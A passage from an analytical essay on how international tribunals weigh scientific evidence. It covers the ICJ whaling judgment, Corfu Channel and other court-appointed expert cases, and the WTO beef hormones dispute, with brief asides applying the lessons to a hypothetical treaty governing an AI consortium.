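- Japanese scientists had not always explained clearly how they set their sample sizes, the number of whales to be killed each year.
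- His impression was that the need for funding had influenced those numbers, though he saw nothing wrong with that.
- The fin whale plan was "not very well conceived". Most fin whales lived north of the research area, and Japan's ships could take only the smaller ones, so a random sample was impossible.
- The six-year period that Japan had used to calculate the minke target was "arbitrary".
- JARPA II could co-operate better with other Japanese research institutes.

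Walløe's concessions probably damaged Japan's case more than anything Australia's experts said, because Japan could not dismiss its own witness as partisan. Mangel, one of Australia's experts, had testified that the plan gave a range of possible sample sizes and then used one without explaining the choice. Once Walløe accepted that the explanations were not always clear, the judges could treat the point as undisputed.

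The International Court of Justice mostly avoided deciding scientific questions on which the experts still disagreed. Australia's experts doubted that the wax-like plugs in whales' ears gave reliable ages, and that scientists had much left to learn from stomach contents. Walløe disputed both criticisms. The Court called this a matter of scientific opinion and did not decide who was right.

Cross-examination therefore helped the judges mainly by showing them which facts they did not have to decide. Mangel said that Japan could get nearly the same accuracy by killing fewer whales, and the Court noted this opinion because Japan had not refuted it. But nobody independent tested that claim or Walløe's private calculations.

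Mangel and Gales later praised the result in an article for *Science*, written with William de la Mare, who had been a scientific adviser on Australia's legal team. They called the Court's approach "a model for separating scientific matters and the nonscientific agenda" in other complicated disputes (quoted in Gogarty and Lawrence, *The ICJ Whaling Case*, 2017). Their approval is unsurprising because they had helped to win the case, although the Court had rejected Mangel's own definition of scientific research.

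### How closely should judges look?

Japan argued that Article VIII gave it a margin of discretion because a government could set the conditions it thought fit. The Court agreed that a government could refuse a permit or attach conditions to it, but held that whether the whaling was for purposes of scientific research could not "depend simply on that State's perception".

The parties disagreed about how far the Court could review Japan's decision. Australia argued that if judges checked only for good faith, and strongly presumed it, states could not manage whales collectively. It wanted the Court to examine the programme's design, implementation and results. New Zealand argued that the question was simply whether Japan had complied with the treaty.

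Japan at first argued that judges could ask only whether its decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or made in bad faith, and could not assess scientific policy. Near the end of the hearings, it agreed with the other two states that the test was whether a state's decision was "objectively reasonable". By this Japan meant that the decision rested on "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence", a phrase its counsel took from a World Trade Organization ruling on beef hormones.

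The Court then set out a test that asked whether the programme involves scientific research and whether, in its use of lethal methods, its design and implementation are reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives. The judges said that they would look to the government that had granted the permits to explain the objective basis for its decision, and that they would not resolve disputes about scientific or whaling policy.

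*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Owada* (2014) called this a "gross misrepresentation" of what the two sides had accepted. Owada, the Court's Japanese judge, pointed out that Japan had agreed to a test for a state's decision. The majority applied the test to the programme's design and implementation, as Australia had wanted. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Yusuf* (2014) made a similar complaint and noted that even Australia had described the design only as "instructive" evidence of Japan's purpose.

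The dissenters were right that Japan had conceded less than the majority implied, but they disagreed about what the test should have been. Bennouna accepted the majority's wording but argued that the judges had failed to apply it (*Dissenting opinion of Judge Bennouna*, 2014). Abraham agreed with the majority that a state cannot decide for itself whether its whaling is scientific, but he thought the words "for purposes of" required the judges to examine what Japan was really trying to achieve.

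### Leaving "scientific research" undefined

Australia offered the Court a definition based on Mangel's evidence. Research under the convention had to have defined and achievable objectives, use appropriate methods, go through peer review and avoid harming whale stocks. Killing whales would count as an appropriate method only if no other method could achieve the objectives.

Japan proposed no alternative. It replied that an expert's views cannot determine what a treaty means, and the Court largely agreed. The judges thought the four criteria described what one expert considered well-conceived research, rather than what "scientific research" meant in the convention. They saw no need to define the term themselves. In a single paragraph, they found that JARPA II could "broadly be characterized" as scientific research because scientific staff were systematically collecting and analysing data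 to pursue aims that the Scientific Committee recognised.

The rest of the case therefore depended on the words "for purposes of". The Court said it would consider the decision to use lethal methods, the number of whales, how Japan had chosen that number and whether the catches matched it. It would also look at the programme's timetable, scientific output and co-operation with related research. It would not judge whether Japan's aims were important or whether JARPA II was the best way to pursue them.

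Officials' private motives did not matter. A government could also seek to protect jobs or supply whale meat, as long as the research aims alone justified the programme. It could sell the meat to pay for research, but it could not raise money by killing more whales than the research reasonably required.

### Why 850 minke whales?

The judges first asked whether Japan needed to kill whales at all. Both sides accepted that researchers cannot examine internal organs or stomach contents without killing the animal, so the Court found that lethal methods were not unreasonable in themselves. But Japan had told the Court that it killed no more whales than it considered necessary, and the judges thought this implied that somebody had studied non-lethal alternatives. Australia's experts had described 20 years of progress in methods such as satellite tagging and biopsy sampling, which takes a small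 piece of tissue from a living whale.

At the hearings, a judge asked Japan what analysis it had done before setting its targets. Japan pointed to two documents. One was a one-page summary of a disagreement in the Scientific Committee in 1997, eight years before JARPA II began. The other was an unpublished paper about the earlier programme, written in 2007, two years after JARPA II began. The paper described lethal methods as "more desirable" because they could recover the cost of research. The Court found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales and rely more on non-lethal methods.

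The judges then examined the catch targets. JARPA had aimed to kill about 400 minke whales a year in its last seasons, and JARPA II roughly doubled that. Japan's scientists had set the new figure in five steps. They listed what they wanted to measure, such as the proportion of mature females that were pregnant, and chose a way to measure each item. They calculated how many whales each measurement would need under various assumptions, and picked a figure or range from the results. Finally, they chose one overall number that would serve most of the measurements.

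The two sides disagreed about the inputs the scientists used in their equation, not about the equation itself. The table gives Japan's calculations of the annual catch needed to detect a falling pregnancy rate, assuming that 90 per cent of mature females were pregnant at the start.

| Length of study | To detect a 1% rate of decline | To detect a 1.5% rate | To detect a 2% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
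| 6 years | 1,617 whales | 663 whales | 348 whales |
| 12 years | 213 whales | 87 whales | 45 whales |

The researchers chose a six-year period and recommended a catch of 663 to 1,617 whales. If they had allowed 12 years to detect the 1.5 per cent rate, they would have needed 87 whales.

The Court faulted Japan for not explaining consistently why it chose six years. It said that it had no basis for calling the period itself unreasonable and was in no position to decide whether one value was scientifically better than another. Japan gave no reason in its research plan. In its written case, it said that it needed at least three sets of data from each area, and its ships visited each area only every other season. At the hearings, it first linked the six years to the Scientific Committee's reviews of JARPA II, then withdrew that explanation and linked them to the review period for the commission's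 method of setting catch limits.

Six measurements determined the overall target, but the plan explained its choice of values in any detail for only one, the age at which minke whales become sexually mature. Yet the choices consistently led to a total of about 850. Australia argued that Japan had started with the total and worked backwards. The judges accepted that the missing explanations did not prove the choices were scientifically unjustified, but said they lent support to Australia's theory.

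The plan's treatment of fin and humpback whales also weakened Japan's case. Japan had justified the larger minke catch mainly by the new aims of studying the ecosystem and competition between species, for which it said it needed all three species. But the plan used a 12-year period for fin and humpback whales, even though reviewers were due to assess the programme after six. It also set a target of 50 whales of each species, although the plan's own calculations showed that at least 131 of each were needed to detect a particular change in the age of maturity.

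This was the strongest part of the Court's reasoning. All the figures came from Japan's own plan, and a judge needs no training in biology to see that 50 is less than 131, or that researchers cannot compare three species after six years if results for two of them will take 12.

### Targets and catches

Japan also failed to carry out its plan, as the International Court of Justice showed by comparing the targets with the catches.

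| Species | Annual target | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Minke | 850, plus or minus 10% | 853 in the first season, about 450 a year on average, 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin | 50, after two seasons at 10 | 18 in total over the first seven seasons |
| Humpback | 50, after two seasons at zero | None |

Japan had an explanation for each shortfall. It said it had spared the humpbacks at the request of the whaling commission's chair, and that its main ship could not haul larger fin whales aboard. Japan also said that a fire on that ship and sabotage by anti-whaling activists had reduced the minke catch. The judges thought it plausible that sabotage had contributed, but minke catches had already dropped to 505 and 551 in the two seasons before the incidents Japan described.

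Japan's response to the shortfall counted against it. It kept the same aims and targets year after year, yet told the Court that a smaller catch could still produce useful results if the research lasted longer or scientists accepted less accuracy. That made it harder to justify a target of 850. Japan also said that it could use data from living fin and humpback whales in its ecosystem model, which suggested that modelling the ecosystem did not strictly require killing them.

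Bennouna objected that, on this reasoning, Japan would have had a credible research programme if it had killed every whale it planned to. He thought this contradicted the Court's preference for non-lethal methods. The tension is real, because the majority held both the high targets and the low catches against Japan, but the two criticisms are compatible. If a researcher insists on 850 samples, collects 450 and reports that the work is going well, it is fair to doubt that 850 were necessary.

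The Court's treatment of scientific output was less convincing. JARPA II had killed about 3,600 minke whales, and Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers. One used data from seven whales and the other from two, and neither related to the programme's aims. The judges called the output limited. But they also accepted that the main results would come only after the six-year and 12-year study periods. The first of those had ended only about two years before the hearings, and scientific papers often take that long to appear.

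### Twelve votes to four

The Court found, by twelve votes to four, that the permits for JARPA II fell outside Article VIII and that Japan had broken all three rules Australia relied on. Judges Owada, Abraham, Bennouna and Yusuf voted against. Judges Keith and Greenwood, who had defended the Court's handling of the evidence in Pulp Mills, were in the majority.

The Court did not decide whether JARPA II was commercial. It interpreted the three rules as covering all whaling except genuine research and subsistence hunting by aboriginal peoples, so a programme that did not qualify under Article VIII automatically broke them. Bennouna disagreed because two of the three rules refer expressly to commercial whaling. He did not think JARPA II was commercial, since the money from the meat went to a non-profit research institute.

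The judges also found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had met its duty to submit its plan to the Scientific Committee. The result was the reverse of that in Pulp Mills, where Uruguay had broken the procedural rules but not the substantive ones.

The Court ordered Japan to revoke its existing JARPA II permits and issue no more under that programme. Australia had also asked for an order against any future permits that were not for scientific research. The judges refused because the convention already forbade such permits, but said they expected Japan to take account of their reasoning if it considered issuing new permits.

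### Who had to prove what?

Australia brought the case, and the ICJ normally expects a state to prove the facts it asserts. Yet Japan lost because the Court concluded that the evidence "does not establish" that JARPA II's design and implementation were reasonable. Judge Owada argued that this put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Since Article VIII gives governments the power to issue permits, he thought Australia should have had to show that JARPA II was unreasonable.

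Abraham went further and argued that Japan deserved "a quite strong presumption in its favour". Australia was in effect accusing Japan of disguising commercial whaling as research, and international courts presume that states act in good faith. The majority said it did not need to rule on bad faith. Abraham thought this was true only in form, because the judges could not reject a programme Japan had presented as research without casting doubt on Japan's honesty. He wrote that such a finding needed solid evidence, but the Court had relied on weak arguments and sometimes on "mere doubts, suppositions or approximations".

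Bennouna made the same point about the language of the judgment. The judges repeatedly say that a fact raises concerns or casts doubt, and he replied that "a series of concerns cannot result in certainty". Yusuf added that judges should not investigate a state's motives as long as its permits comply with the treaty.

The majority's test partly avoided the question of Japan's good faith. A court that asks only whether a programme's means fit its stated aims can rule against a state without finding that it lied, because an honest government can also run a badly designed programme. But the majority did not keep strictly to that question, and parts of its judgment suggest that Japan had a hidden purpose. It wrote that weaknesses in Japan's explanations gave weight to Australia's theory that Japan's priority was to keep whaling without a pause. It also quoted the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency,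 who had told a parliamentary committee in 2012 that the programme was needed for "a stable supply of minke whale meat".

The best defence of the Court's approach to the burden of proof is practical. Japan was relying on an exemption, and it alone knew how its scientists had chosen their sample sizes. If Australia had had to prove that there was no good reason for a sample size of 850, Japan could have won by saying nothing. Yet in Pulp Mills the Court had left the burden on Argentina even though, according to Argentina, Uruguay had much better access to information about the mill. The Court never explained the difference, so states cannot safely predict from these two cases which side will lose when a technical explanation is incomplete.

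A treaty could settle in advance who bears the burden of proof. An AI consortium would benefit from secrecy if its monopoly lasted until a state proved that the ending condition had been met. Requiring the consortium to justify each extension, as Japan had to justify its permits, would make poor explanations count against it.

### Did the judges do science after all?

Owada thought the Court had taken on work it was unqualified to do. He wrote that judges cannot give a scientifically meaningful answer to what counts as research and "should not try to pretend" that they can. He asked what kind of reasonableness the majority meant. If they meant legal reasonableness, the answer under the convention was already to trust the good-faith judgment of the state that issued the permit. If they meant scientific reasonableness, the Court could not assess it without examining the programme as a scientist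 would.

Owada also argued that the majority had reversed the purpose of the test it borrowed from trade law. In trade cases, the test stopped judges from replacing a government's scientific assessment with their own. A government could rely on a minority scientific view if it came from a respected source. In his view, the majority used the same words to justify a fresh assessment of the whole programme.

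Yusuf criticised the Court's reasoning on sample sizes. The Court held that the targets were larger than reasonable, but it never said what a reasonable number would be or how to calculate one. He would have asked whether Japan had followed the convention and the commission's guidelines, which required a proposal to state its objectives, explain its methods and assess the effect on whale stocks. He concluded from the record that Japan had done so.

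He and Bennouna thought the rest was a matter for the Scientific Committee, which was due to review JARPA II later in 2014. Yusuf noted that the committee had recommended against permits for South Korea in 1987 but had never done so for JARPA II. It had even recommended using some of the programme's data.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because the committee could not have resolved the dispute. It had no power to refuse permits, and 63 of its scientists had declined to take part in the 2005 review of JARPA II because the committee had not yet evaluated the first programme. Still, the judges could have waited a few months for the committee's findings.

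Yusuf also saw a contradiction in the judgment's central finding that JARPA II was scientific research but not for purposes of scientific research. He joked that the programme must have stumbled into science by "serendipity". Owada called the distinction artificial. But it makes sense in everyday cases. If a clinic takes ten blood samples from every patient, tests one and sells the other nine, it is carrying out medical tests, but the tests do not explain why it takes most of the blood.

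The comparison also shows a gap in the judgment. The clinic's first sample would still be legitimate. The Court likewise accepted that some lethal sampling was reasonable, yet it rejected every permit. Abraham came closer to a partial answer. He thought a manifestly excessive scale would suggest that a programme was not purely scientific, and that it would lose its exemption at least to that extent, but he did not think JARPA II's scale met that description.

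Gogarty and Lawrence criticise the judgment from the opposite direction. They argue that the Court adopted a definition of science while claiming not to. They also find the test circular, because a state judged against its own objectives can shape its own obligations. They think the judges should have interpreted "scientific research" under the ordinary rules for reading treaties, with help from court-appointed experts.

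At least two parts of the judgment support the first criticism. The Court refused to make peer review a requirement, but then counted Japan's peer-reviewed papers. It also refused to hold that researchers may kill whales only when no other method will work, but then criticised Japan for failing to study other methods. The Court thus used two of Mangel's four criteria as evidence after rejecting them as rules. The judges would have been more candid if they had said that these were ordinary signs of serious research and that a programme lacking most of them needed a good explanation.

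Even so, most of the reasoning that decided the case was within a lawyer's competence. Judges often have to ask whether a government's measures fit the reasons it gives for them. They can compare a plan with its results, notice when a party changes its story and ask for the study that supposedly supports a claim. The majority did these things well and did not try to settle the scientific questions on which the experts disagreed. Owada presents a choice between legal and scientific reasonableness, but a judge can also test the quality of an explanation without deciding the underlying science.

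Judging a programme by its own stated aims may reward good paperwork. The Court might have accepted JARPA II with the same catch if Japan had explained its choices consistently, and a scientifically sound programme could fail because its plan was poorly written.

Courts could use the same method on an AI consortium that had published its own tests for the ending condition. Judges could ask whether it ran those tests, whether the results supported its conclusion and why it chose a particular threshold. But a consortium that writes its own tests could choose ones that no system would ever pass.

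### Japan's response

Japan expressed "deep disappointment" but said it would abide by the judgment. Later in 2014 it continued whaling in the North Pacific under a separate research programme that was not part of the case. In 2015 it announced a new Antarctic programme, NEWREP-A, with a quota of 333 whales a year for 12 years, about 4,000 in total. A 2015 post on the legal blog Völkerrechtsblog suggested that Owada's dissent could be read as the unofficial Japanese understanding of the case, and that it helped explain why the judgment might not have convinced the authorities in Tokyo.

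On paper, the new programme answered some of the Court's criticisms. It had a fixed length, and its annual quota was well under half of JARPA II's minke target. The quota was also below JARPA II's average catch of about 450 minkes a year, though well above the 103 killed in 2012–13. But according to Gogarty and Lawrence, two members of the Scientific Committee wrote in *Nature* that Japan had "failed to alter its plans in any meaningful way", and *National Geographic* accused Japan of blatantly disregarding the judgment.

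NEWREP-A did not plainly violate the Court's order, which covered only permits under JARPA II. Whether it satisfied Article VIII was a separate question, and the judgment contained no definition of scientific research or maximum catch that could settle it. Answering it would have required a new case and a similar examination of the new plan's calculations.

Australia had been able to sue because both countries had filed declarations accepting the Court's jurisdiction in advance. In 2015 Japan changed its declaration to exclude further disputes about whaling, which made another case much harder to bring. It then left the whaling convention on 30 June 2019, ended its Antarctic hunt and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, where the moratorium no longer binds it. The convention allows members to leave, and New Zealand had done so in 1968 before rejoining in 1976. An AI treaty with a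 similar exit clause would let a state that lost in court leave in the same way.

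## When the Court appoints its own experts: Corfu Channel, the Costa Rica–Nicaragua coast and the Congo reparations

In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the International Court of Justice chose its own experts, sent them to the place in dispute and let both states comment on their reports. The *Pulp Mills* dissenters wanted the Court to do the same sixty years later. The Court has rarely used this method since 1949. It worked well when the experts examined a coastline, but much less well when they had to count and value the losses of a war.

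### Could Albania have missed the minelaying?

On 22 October 1946 four British warships sailed through the North Corfu Channel, a strait between Albania and Greece. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine, and the destroyer *Volage* struck another while towing it away. Forty-four sailors died. Three weeks later British minesweepers found 22 moored mines in the same Albanian waters.

Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. Its main witness, a former Yugoslav naval officer, said he had seen mines loaded onto two Yugoslav ships, but the Court held that such a grave charge needed more certainty. As a fallback, Britain argued that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. The judges refused to presume this just because Albania controlled its own waters. But since a state can seldom collect direct evidence in another state's waters, they let Britain rely on circumstantial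 evidence, as long as it left "no room for reasonable doubt".

In Corfu Channel, both governments had called naval officers to testify, but after three weeks of testimony they still disagreed on several technical points. On 17 December 1948 the Court appointed three officers from other navies: Commodore Bull of Norway, Commodore Forshell of Sweden and Lieutenant-Commander Elfferich of the Netherlands. Among other things, it asked them whether anyone could have moored the mines without the Albanian authorities noticing, given how closely those authorities watched the coast.

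The experts worked from documents and reported within about three weeks. The judges did not find their answer entirely conclusive, so they told them to investigate on site. Bull was too ill to travel, so the other two ran a test on the moonless evening of 28 January 1949 at St George's Monastery, where Albania had a lookout post. Albanian officials and both sides' experts watched. The test used a blacked-out 27-metre motor ship that sat low in the water and had no funnel or bridge. Observers at the monastery heard its engine from 1,800 metres away. They sighted the ship at 570 metres and could still see it at about 1,900.

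The experts also estimated that the minelayers would have spent two to two and a half hours in the area. The ships must have passed within about 500 metres of the shore. The experts called it "indisputable" that the coastguards must have noticed the minelaying if they had binoculars and kept a normal lookout at three named posts in normal weather.

Albania and Britain commented on the first report at the hearings and on the second in writing. Three judges also sent questions to the experts, who answered them in two days. The Court gave the experts' findings "great weight" and considered them together with Albania's behaviour. Albania had guarded the strait so closely that it fired towards British cruisers in May 1946. Yet when it learned of the minefield, it protested about the British minesweepers and not about the mines. By eleven votes to five, the Court held Albania responsible for the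 explosions.

Judge Zoričić was not convinced. Nobody had proved that there was a lookout at Denta Point, the only one of the three posts from which a lookout would certainly have seen the mines being laid. The monastery was 2,000 metres from the nearest mine, slightly beyond the distance at which the test ship had remained visible. Lookouts there might have seen ships pass without realising that they were about to lay mines. The date of the minelaying and the weather that night were also unknown.

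The majority dealt with the missing post by relying only on what the experts had said about the other two, which Albania had admitted manning. That is a reasonable answer, though it does not resolve the question of the weather. The experts had established what a watchful lookout would have noticed, and the judges had to decide from other evidence whether Albania had been watchful. Yusuf misses this distinction in his 2018 speech, where he says the experts found that the mines could not have been laid without Albania knowing.

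Some of the experts' other answers rested on less evidence. The Court had asked whether Britain's earlier mine clearance had been effective, but the minesweeping reports were not available. The experts noted the Royal Navy's great experience and assumed that it had cleared the mines with the greatest possible care. A party's expert would probably have faced hard questions about that assumption.

### The naval orders Britain would not produce

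Albania complained in turn that the British squadron had violated its sovereignty, partly because the ships were under orders to observe its coastal defences. The commander of *Volage* had written in his report that the crew made the most of their chance to study those defences, and he mentioned a set of documents labelled XCU.

The Court asked for these documents. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about them. The judges accepted that they could not know what the orders contained, but declined to draw any conclusion from the refusal that differed from what the events themselves supported. They noted Britain's statement that the orders dealt only with what to do if the ships were fired on from the coast. Other evidence showed that the ships had sailed in line with their guns in the normal position and had not fired even after the explosions.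 By fourteen votes to two, the Court found that the passage had not violated Albania's sovereignty.

The Court counted Albania's silence about the minefield, and its failure to investigate, as evidence that Albania had known about it, but drew no adverse conclusion from Britain's refusal to disclose its orders. This difference is partly defensible, because the judges had independent evidence of how the ships behaved. But the orders might have shown why they behaved that way, and only Britain had access to them. Devaney thinks the Court would still be reluctant to hold a refusal of this kind against a state.

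Britain had also collected evidence by force, sweeping the channel for mines in November 1946 over Albania's objections. It later argued that it had to secure the mines before somebody removed them. The Court unanimously held that the sweep violated Albanian sovereignty, and said that a right to seize evidence abroad would in practice belong to the most powerful states. It still relied on the mines Britain had found.

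These rulings leave a state in a weak position when its opponent holds the decisive evidence. The state cannot lawfully seize it, and the opponent may lose little by withholding it. An AI consortium asked for test results or access to its models could refuse on security grounds, and its concern would often be sincere.

Albania stopped taking part in the Corfu Channel case before the Court fixed the compensation, so the judges appointed two Dutch naval specialists, Rear-Admiral Berck and the naval construction director de Rooy, to check Britain's figures. The Court's order of November 1949, reproduced by WorldCourts, required both men to declare that they would not reveal any secrets they learned, and gave them less than two weeks to report. Their valuation was higher than Britain's, according to Çakır, but the Court held that it could not award more than Britain had claimed.

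A similar promise might let an expert inspect material that one state will not show the other. The excluded state would have to accept a report whose basis it could not check. This would still be better than relying on an unnamed internal expert, because the state would at least know who had inspected the material and what they had concluded.

### A coastline that had moved

By Yusuf's count, the Court used Article 50 only once between 1949 and 2016. That was in 1984, when Canada and the United States jointly nominated Commander Peter Beazley to help describe and plot their maritime boundary. Individual judges sometimes wanted the Court to appoint experts more often. In a 1999 dispute between Botswana and Namibia over a river island, the two sides' experts contradicted each other, and Judge Oda complained that the Court had needed its own hydrologist.

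The Court next appointed experts in a dispute over where Costa Rica and Nicaragua meet on the Caribbean coast. In 2015 it had held that Costa Rica's territory extended along the right bank of the San Juan River to the river's mouth. Neither government had supplied detailed information about the coast there, so the judgment left the coast's layout unclear. To draw the maritime boundary, the judges now had to know where the land ended.

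In April 2016 the Court told both governments that it was thinking of sending experts. Costa Rica welcomed the idea and suggested three geographers. Nicaragua said a visit was unnecessary because the starting point of the boundary was already settled, but it promised to help if the Court went ahead. In an earlier case, in 2014, Nicaragua had been the one asking for a neutral expert, and Costa Rica had seen no need for one. Governments probably judge such proposals by what they expect the expert to find.

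The Court put four questions to the experts, which Devaney sets out in full:

- What are the coordinates of the point where the right bank of the river meets the sea at low water?
- Which point on land today is closest to the one that an earlier boundary award had fixed as the start of the land border?
- Is there a sandbank or other feature between those points, does any of it stay above water at high tide, and is the nearby lagoon separated from the sea?
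- How likely is the area to change greatly in the short and long term?

The Court proposed two professors of geography, Eric Fouache of France and Francisco Gutiérrez of Spain, and gave the parties eight days to comment. Neither party objected, and the Court did not explain how it had found the two men.

Fouache and Gutiérrez visited the coast twice, in December 2016 and March 2017, to see it in both the wet and the dry season. The Court asked the two governments to provide, among other things, a speedboat, local surveyors and workers with picks and shovels. The experts' 92-page report included photographs of each step and recorded failures as well as findings. At one spot, the experts pushed iron rods into the sand to search for an old marker, but the rods were too blunt to go deeper than 50 centimetres, and they found nothing.

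Costa Rica sent comments on the report, while Nicaragua said it had none. Both governments could have questioned the experts at the hearing, but neither did. One judge, Tomka, asked a question in writing. Neither side called its own expert, although both had done so in their previous cases. Their lawyers quoted the report where it supported their arguments.

The 2018 judgment followed the experts closely on the facts. Yusuf says the Court gave Costa Rica the whole of the disputed coast, Isla Portillos, up to the river mouth in light of their findings. The Court placed the start of the land boundary at the end of a sandspit, where the river "currently" meets the sea.

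The legal significance of those facts was more controversial. The majority concluded that changes in the coast had made the old boundary marker irrelevant. Judge Gevorgian observed that this conclusion relied heavily on two of the experts' findings. A geographer can say how far a coast has moved, but whether a border should move with it is a legal question, which the Court had not asked the experts to answer.

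Al-Khasawneh and Simma, who dissented in *Pulp Mills*, sat in this case as extra judges chosen by the parties. Neither commented on the Court's fact-finding.

### Deaths and losses in Congo

In 2005 the Court found that Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo reparation for its unlawful military intervention there. The two governments could not agree on an amount, so the judges had to put a value on deaths, looted minerals and ruined property from a war that had ended long before.

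Çakır reports that Uganda objected strongly when the Court proposed to appoint experts, because it feared they would relieve Congo of having to prove its own losses. Congo welcomed the proposal and said it would not affect the judges' role. The Court went ahead in September 2020 because it considered some of the losses technical, and in October it named four experts: Debarati Guha-Sapir, an epidemiologist; Michael Nest, who studies the trade in conflict minerals; Geoffrey Senogles, an accountant; and Henrik Urdal, a political scientist.

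Judge Sebutinde, the Court's Ugandan member, argued that the earlier appointments had been confined to scientific and technical matters, whereas asking experts to deal with Congo's losses handed them part of the judges' job. Her objection is strongest on the number of deaths. Estimating how many people died in a war requires specialists, but deciding which of those deaths Uganda must pay for also requires a judgment about causes and legal responsibility that an estimate of the total does not provide.

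The parties could comment on the experts' report, as the Rules require. In its 2022 judgment the Court found two of the experts' contributions unconvincing in some respects and set those parts aside. It held that neither the report nor the other evidence established even an approximate number of deaths for which Uganda owed reparation, though it said the evidence suggested a range of 10,000 to 15,000.

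Congo claimed more than $11 billion. The Court awarded $325 million, about 3 per cent of that: $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for damage to property and $60 million for lost natural resources. The judges set these as global sums instead of multiplying a number of victims by an amount for each, so nobody can trace the award for deaths back to an expert's estimate or see how much a better estimate would have changed it.

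The Court's method of valuing losses had already drawn criticism in 2018, when it ordered Nicaragua to compensate Costa Rica for environmental damage. It appointed no expert in that case and made what it called an "overall assessment". According to Devaney, Judge Donoghue complained that the Court had built its method to avoid further fact-finding, and the legal scholar Jason Rudall complained that other courts would learn little from it. The Court did appoint experts in Congo's case, but its reasoning for the amounts it awarded was still hard to follow. If judges depart from an expert's figure, they should explain how they reached their own.

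### Yusuf's case for using experts

Yusuf identified a possible use for experts at each step of a claim that a state has broken international law. They might show that a breach occurred, for example by determining how much sediment harms a river. They might help establish who was responsible, as in Corfu Channel, or whether the state had a valid excuse. They might also value the damage. When a state instead asks the Court to declare its rights, an expert can establish the physical facts on which those rights depend, and Yusuf gave the Costa Rican coast as an example.

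He also thought experts could protect a state that does not appear before the Court. The Court must still satisfy itself that the other side's claim is well founded, and it may need its own experts to do so, as it did when Albania withdrew from the proceedings.

Yusuf's most interesting suggestion is that judges should sometimes be free to consult an expert even on facts the parties do not dispute. The Court normally has no reason to investigate such facts, but when a case affects a shared resource such as the environment, the law in his view also protects people whom neither government represents. This argument would apply with some force to AI. Two states might agree that a safety test had been passed because both wanted to start building, while every other country bore the risk if they were wrong.

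### Cost, delay and control

Cost is the most practical objection to court-appointed experts. The UN General Assembly had to approve spending on the Costa Rican mission, and Yusuf linked his call for wider use of such experts to sufficient funding. Paying for two geographers and a boat costs little compared with years of litigation. Independent testing of a frontier AI system might not, since the experts could need a lot of computing power as well as time.

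How long an expert inquiry takes depends on the question. The first Corfu Channel inquiry took eight weeks from appointment to final answers, including the trip to Albania. The report in the Costa Rica–Nicaragua case took more than ten months because the experts needed to see the coast in two seasons. Both inquiries were short compared with the rest of the proceedings.

Access for experts is harder to secure. In the 1980s the United States refused to defend itself against Nicaragua's claim that it was backing armed rebels. The Court considered an expert inquiry but doubted that it would be practical or desirable, since investigators might have had to visit neighbouring countries and even the United States. Judge Schwebel replied that investigators could at least have examined the evidence that governments in the region said they held.

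Critics also worry that the choice of expert decides the case. The cases give this some support. Çakır cites a description of the first Corfu Channel judgment as close to a formal endorsement of the experts' report, and in the Costa Rican case the judges found the facts much as the experts had reported them. But those experts had measured things that others could measure again. The risk is greater when specialists disagree about method, because choosing an expert may then amount to choosing an answer. It would be acute in a dispute over an AI monopoly, where many of the people qualified to run the tests would probably have worked for the consortium.

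The Congo judgment weakens the related fear that judges will leave their task to experts, since the Court showed that it could reject its own experts' work. But it did so late in the case, when the judges had no other neutral estimate to use.

### Proposals for clearer rules

The Court's Rules give little guidance on how it should select experts or what the parties may do if they object. Some scholars have proposed a standing scientific advisory body. Another suggestion is for the Court to meet international organisations before the hearings and draw on their specialists. Judge Bennouna prefers to leave the Court as much flexibility as possible.

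Devaney proposes a more modest reform through a practice direction, a set of instructions the Court can issue without amending its Statute. Under his draft, the Court would first ask the parties whether an expert is needed and what the expert should examine. The president and the Registry would then propose names. A party could object that a candidate lacked competence, had a conflict of interest, appeared biased or was less suitable than someone else, but it could not block an appointment altogether. The expert's instructions would exclude legal questions. Both parties could comment on the report and question the experts who wrote it.

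Most of this would turn the practice in the Costa Rican case into a general rule. The most useful addition is letting parties argue that another candidate would be better suited, because it would reveal disagreements about method before the work began. Devaney also wants judges to be able to consult the expert after receiving the report, so that they don't need unnamed internal experts. That would help only if the parties also saw the expert's later answers, since otherwise the judges would still be getting advice in secret.

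The draft is weakest on access. It requires the parties to cooperate in good faith and open relevant sites, but it sets no penalty for refusing, and Britain could also have withheld its naval orders under these rules. States writing an AI treaty could require the consortium to admit court-appointed experts under a promise of secrecy, and require the judges to treat the disputed fact as proved against the consortium if it refuses.

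## The beef hormones dispute at the World Trade Organization: has the condition for lifting sanctions been met?

In 2005 the European Union asked a panel at the World Trade Organization (WTO) to rule that the United States and Canada must lift their trade sanctions against it. The sanctions could last only until the EU had corrected a breach of trade law, and the EU said a new directive, supported by new scientific studies, had done so. The case is probably the closest an international tribunal has come to ruling on something like an AI ending condition. In *United States* (2008), better known as *Continued Suspension*, the WTO's appeal judges rejected the panel's scientific findings but could not determine whether the EU had met the condition.

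### The ban and the sanctions

Some North American farmers give their cattle hormones to make them grow faster. The EU, which appeared in the case under its older name, the European Communities, bans meat from cattle treated with any of six such hormones. Three of the six (oestradiol, progesterone and testosterone) occur naturally in the body, and the other three are synthetic.

The SPS Agreement, the WTO treaty on food safety and animal and plant health, allows members to protect health more strictly than international standards require. However, under Article 5.1, they must base their measures on a risk assessment. Article 5.7 allows a provisional measure when there is too little evidence for a proper assessment, as long as the government seeks more information and reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

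A WTO case starts before a panel, usually of three people, which finds the facts and applies the law. Either side can then appeal to the Appellate Body on points of law. In 1998 the Appellate Body ruled against the EU's ban. The EU's studies showed that the hormones carried a general risk of cancer, but did not examine the residues in meat from treated cattle. The EU needed evidence about the risk it was trying to prevent, although it did not have to put a number on that risk.

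An arbitrator gave the EU until 13 May 1999 to comply. The day before the deadline, the EU told the WTO that it had begun a further risk assessment and could not lift the ban. The United States and Canada then obtained permission to retaliate. Arbitrators valued their lost exports at US$116.8 million and C$11.3 million a year, and that summer the two countries imposed 100 per cent duties on a range of European products.

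Under Article 22.8 of the WTO's dispute rules, such sanctions must end when the offending state removes the measure that broke the rules, provides another solution to the harm, or reaches a settlement with the other side. The new case was about whether the first condition had been met.

### Who decides that the breach is over?

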